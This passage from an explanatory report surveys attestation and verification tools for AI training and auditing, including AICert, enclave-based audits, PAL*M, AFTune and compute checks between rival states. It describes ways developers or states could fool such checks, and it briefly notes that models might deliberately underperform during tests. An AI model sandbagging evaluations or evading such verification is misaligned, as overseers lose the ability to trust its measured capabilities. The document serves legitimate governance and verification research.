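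Switching to an H100 may not remove the need to trust the cloud provider. Millet concedes that some providers require customers to use the provider's own attestation process, and that customers get the full protection only on "bare metal", a physical server without the provider's hypervisor. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, describes a private chat system run on Azure's confidential H100s, and acknowledges that the demonstration still required trust in Azure because the virtual machines ran closed-source code. Aguirre and Millet say they want AICert to support Azure's confidential GPUs first. That would help keep the training data private, but Microsoft would probably still be vouching for the certificate.

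### Limits on who could use it

Mithril Security warns people not to use AICert in production, and Aguirre and Millet acknowledge that no third party has audited it and that its robustness is untested. AICert runs only on Azure. It also doesn't keep training data confidential, which matters little while the data has to be public anyway but makes it unsuitable for a hospital that wants to fine-tune a model on patient records. Millet planned to add confidential fine-tuning by the summer of 2025.

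The restriction to fine-tuning will be harder to lift. Developers train large models from scratch on many machines, while an AICert certificate relies on the log of a single virtual machine. A certificate for a full training run would have to link the logs of all the machines and cover the data passing between them. A smaller obstacle is that, according to Microsoft's current list of supported machines, the security feature that provides the vTPM is not available on Azure's ND A100 v4 series, whose machines have eight A100s each, though other machines in the ND family support it.

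## What later systems add, and what checks between states would need

Neither tool became a product. In the summer of 2024, Millet reported that work to run the company's related GPU software outside Azure was in final testing, and hoped to extend AICert from fine-tuning to full training. By the following spring, the tools' public code had none of the promised extensions, including GPU support and confidential fine-tuning. Mithril Security's AICert repository had last changed on 25 June 2024, about a month before the launch. In August 2025, RAND's security guide still noted that AICert was not for production use.

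By then H Company, a Paris startup that builds AI agents, had bought Mithril Security. Sifted's *Secretive AI startup H Company releases series of new agents* (2025) puts the purchase in 2024, while others give May 2025. The earlier date is more likely, because H released its agent Runner H in November 2024, and according to French Tech Journal's *La Machine 29*, that was after the purchase. Mithril had recently turned to LaVague, a framework for building agents that use websites. H's chief executive at the time, Charles Kantor, told Sifted that H had wanted Mithril's security expertise and staff, not its web product.

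Other research groups have since worked on some of the gaps that the two tools left.

### Testing a model without seeing it

AICert can't show how a model behaves, and it doesn't help people who use a model through an API. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by running the safety test inside an enclave.

The enclave starts from a public software image and includes its public key in its quote, as in attested TLS. The developer encrypts the model so that only this enclave can read it, and the auditor does the same with the test questions and the testing code. The enclave runs the test, signs a single overall score together with hashes of the model and the test, and releases them for publication in a public log. Because the developer never sees the questions, it can't train the model on them.

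Users later talk to the model through another enclave, which loads only a model whose hash matches the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the audited model and its score. A provider that secretly switched models after the audit could no longer produce these statements.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use ordinary processors. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without one, and $0.12 on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report the enclave's cost as 2.2 times that of a processor and 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the second figure is for a processor without an enclave. At their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. It was also about 110 times slower, at 1.84 tokens per second. Generating 10 million tokens for a test would take one enclave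 about nine weeks and cost $580, whereas the GPU would finish in 14 hours for $12. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version using confidential GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

They had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave, and the compressed version answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on the GPU. Their design lets a developer audit the compressed version and deploy the full one, so users would have to accept the published score as an approximation. They also mention models that deliberately underperform during tests, which an enclave wouldn't detect because it would accurately record the low score.

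### Proving facts about secret data

AICert requires public training data and lets the cloud provider read it. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, remove both restrictions by combining an Nvidia H100 with Intel TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine where SGX protects a single program. Their system can attest to fine-tuning, test results, chat sessions and statistics about a dataset. A hospital could prove that 40 per cent of the patients in its training data were over 65 without showing anyone the records. (This wouldn't prove that the records were genuine.)

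The main technical difficulty is that training data often doesn't fit in protected memory. The Pile, a widely used collection of text, takes up more than 800 gigabytes. Most of it has to stay on an ordinary disk, where the machine's operator could alter a record after the enclave hashes the file but before the training program uses it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it.

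But training programs usually read records in random order, and a running hash like the one in AICert's registers gives a different result for every order. PAL\*M uses a multiset hash, which combines the hashes of the records in a way that ignores order. Addition has the same property:

*h*(*a*) + *h*(*b*) + *h*(*c*) = *h*(*c*) + *h*(*a*) + *h*(*b*)

If the operator changes a record, the total changes, but shuffling the records has no effect.

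Chantasantitam and colleagues measured an overhead of less than 11 per cent for common operations. They used Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, to confirm that their protocol is sound if the hardware works as described. But they exclude physical attacks, including the kind that exposed Intel's signing keys in 2025. PAL\*M is therefore more convincing when a hospital rents machines from a cloud company than when a developer trains on its own servers and has a reason to cheat.

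### Rechecking part of a run

Nvidia now supports confidential computing across several GPUs in one server, so the 2025 statement by Schnabl and colleagues that confidential GPUs could not work together is out of date for that case. But large models need many servers. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), Jin, Zhang and colleagues consider it impractical to put the whole process inside enclaves, partly because enclave support varies so much between types of AI chip.

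AFTune leaves fine-tuning on ordinary GPUs and uses an enclave on a normal processor to recheck small parts of the run afterwards. It divides the run into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps. During the run, the provider stores the numbers that pass between blocks and sends hashes of them to the customer. The customer later picks some blocks at random. For each one, the enclave checks the stored numbers against the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results with the stored numbers, allowing for small rounding differences that would change a hash.

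Suppose a model has 32 layers and trains for 3,000 steps, and each block covers 4 layers and 3 steps. The run has 8 × 1,000 = 8,000 blocks. If the provider falsifies a fraction *f* of them and the customer checks *n*, the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the provider falsified 1 per cent of the blocks, 300 checks would catch it about 95 per cent of the time. But a provider could train honestly except for one group of three steps, in which it replaced all the weights. That would falsify only 8 blocks, and the same 300 checks would catch it about 26 per cent of the time.

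Baker and colleagues, in RAND's *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a similar trick in which a developer joins the records of two different runs. They point out that random checks would probably miss the join, and recommend also testing every segment in a way that needs little computation, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues report that AFTune adds little to training time. The alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly, reveals nothing else and needs no enclave. They cite one such system that took up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had computed a single token correctly.

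### Lending a model to another country

Industry still uses AIGovTool's basic pattern. Nvidia's reference design for customers who host proprietary models on their own machines also releases the model only to software that has passed attestation.

The Future of Life Institute had suggested that the United States could lease models to allies in this way. Mithril Security wrote about companies leasing models to business clients, but a government is much harder to guard against, because it can afford the best hardware laboratories and nobody can easily sue it for opening a server. A government also has more to lose from the off-switch. An ally that used a leased model in its hospitals or armed forces would need the American server to keep approving its queries, even during a dispute with Washington.

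*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, includes access to AI systems among the resources that states might transfer to each other. Harack and colleagues think states could verify such transfers today if the sender finds the risk of misuse tolerable. They expect better digital checks to help only slightly, because the main obstacle is what the recipient might do with the resource.

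### A certificate from one state to another

Agreements between rival states would require more of the technology. Suppose states A and B agree that nobody will use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A reports a training run that used 25,000 chips for 100 days, with each chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The total is about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is under the limit. A sends B an AICert-style certificate with this total and hashes of the code, data and weights.

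B may have no reason to believe the signature, because A's government could order a cloud provider in its territory to sign a false figure. Moving the signing key into the chip helps only if B trusts the chip's maker. Baker and colleagues note that computer security researchers usually assume at least some of the companies involved are honest, but that here the chip designer, the manufacturer, the cloud provider and the developer might all be cooperating with one government.

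B could ask to take random chips apart and scan them layer by layer for hidden changes, but this destroys the chips and would require their makers to disclose a lot about the designs. For their audits, Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on enclaves from several vendors and letting each party choose which signature to believe. But the model's owner then has to trust every vendor, because one broken enclave is enough to leak the weights.

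Even a truthful certificate covers only the run that A chose to certify. If A has 50,000 chips, the other 25,000 could have done a second run of the same size. If A did the secret run first and declared its result as the "base model", the final model would have taken about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, well over the limit.

Baker and colleagues cite AICert as a limited version of the certificates that states would need. They propose that AI chips permanently run software that issues a certificate for every job, including the chip-hours it used. B could then compare the chip-hours on the certificates with the total the chips could provide. In this example, 50,000 chips running for 100 days provide 120 million chip-hours, and A's certificate accounts for only 60 million, so A would have to explain the other 60 million.

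That works only for chips B knows about. A secret data centre would issue no certificates, and its chips would be missing from the total. To find it, B would need to track chips from the factory onwards or rely on intelligence. Another option is to build chips that stop working properly unless they regularly receive permission. Like AIGovTool's off-switch, this gives whoever grants permission a lot of power. Baker and colleagues therefore discuss requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

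The size of the run creates more places to hide things because thousands of chips constantly exchange data. A could mix in some chips without the recording software and use them to pass unrecorded data or instructions to the others. The chips that run the software would have to check one another's certificates before working together.

A could also cheat through its training code. AICert uses Axolotl, which outsiders can read, but frontier developers write their own software. Baker and colleagues describe a "training" program that copies finished weights out of its data file. Every hash on the certificate would be correct and the amount of computing would look very small, even though the real training had happened elsewhere. B would therefore need some way to examine A's code and data, which A would want to keep secret.

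### Certificates as one check among several

Baker and colleagues conclude that states shouldn't depend on chips alone. They outline six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself.

| Layer | What B could learn about A | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which jobs the chips ran, from signed records | B may not trust the chips, and replacing flawed ones is expensive |
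| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared run | Nobody yet knows how to verify a whole job from this traffic |
| Power meters and other sensors, plus partial repeats of the run | Whether the declared work explains the electricity used | A might fake records that pass the repeats |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whether staff know of a hidden run | Everyone involved may be loyal to A |
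| Interviews with staff | Whether their accounts agree | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Whether A has secret data centres | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

A's certificate belongs in the first layer. In principle this layer gives the clearest view of what a chip did, but Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current or next-generation chips are strong enough. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. Software updates often can't fix hardware flaws, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

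Baker and colleagues also point out that a cheating state will break whichever rule is easiest to evade. If B had a 95 per cent chance of spotting a false certificate but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a secret data centre, A would build the data centre. Better certificates would do little for B until it got better at finding secret data centres.

Harack and colleagues propose a system that builds on AICert's central idea of publishing hashes while keeping the files private. State A's data centres would produce hashes of the code, data and weights they used. A would then take the files to a neutral data centre that both states had built and guarded together. The computers there would confirm that the files matched the hashes, run state B's tests and release only the results. B could then have the code and data inspected, which a certificate can't provide, while A's secrets stayed inside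 the neutral data centre.

The hashes could come from the confidential computing features of existing chips or from new hardware in the network. Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about existing chips than Baker and colleagues, and see potential for using them soon. But they assume that both states inspect all the hardware and monitor it continuously. Inspection and monitoring would address the problem that undermined AIGovTool, where a borrower secretly opens a server. They would not address a back door that the manufacturer built in.

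### How soon states could use this

Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Devices outside the chips might take only months of focused work to design and build, while new features on the chips would take years.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms and reaches a similar conclusion. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now, and so is electricity monitoring as a rough way to find large computing sites. Software can also recognise AI training from a cluster's activity with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers haven't systematically tested it on operators who try to disguise their work.

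The mechanisms that A and B would need most are the least developed. Ansari classifies tamper-resistant counters for a chip's operations as "requires R&D". H100s already count their operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need between 18 months and 4 years to develop better mechanisms, which would take another 4 years to become widespread. The total of 5.5 to 8 years helps explain why Harack and colleagues prefer to add devices around the chips. Ansari also argues that states don't need hardware that nobody can break into, since it may be enough for a break-in to leave evidence, as with nuclear inspections.

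A limit on training might not be enough even if B could verify it. A could stay under 10²⁶ operations and get better answers by letting the finished model do more computing on each question. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) therefore rates 20 mechanisms for governing models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that companies already have in production, but none is adequate when a technically capable state runs the model.
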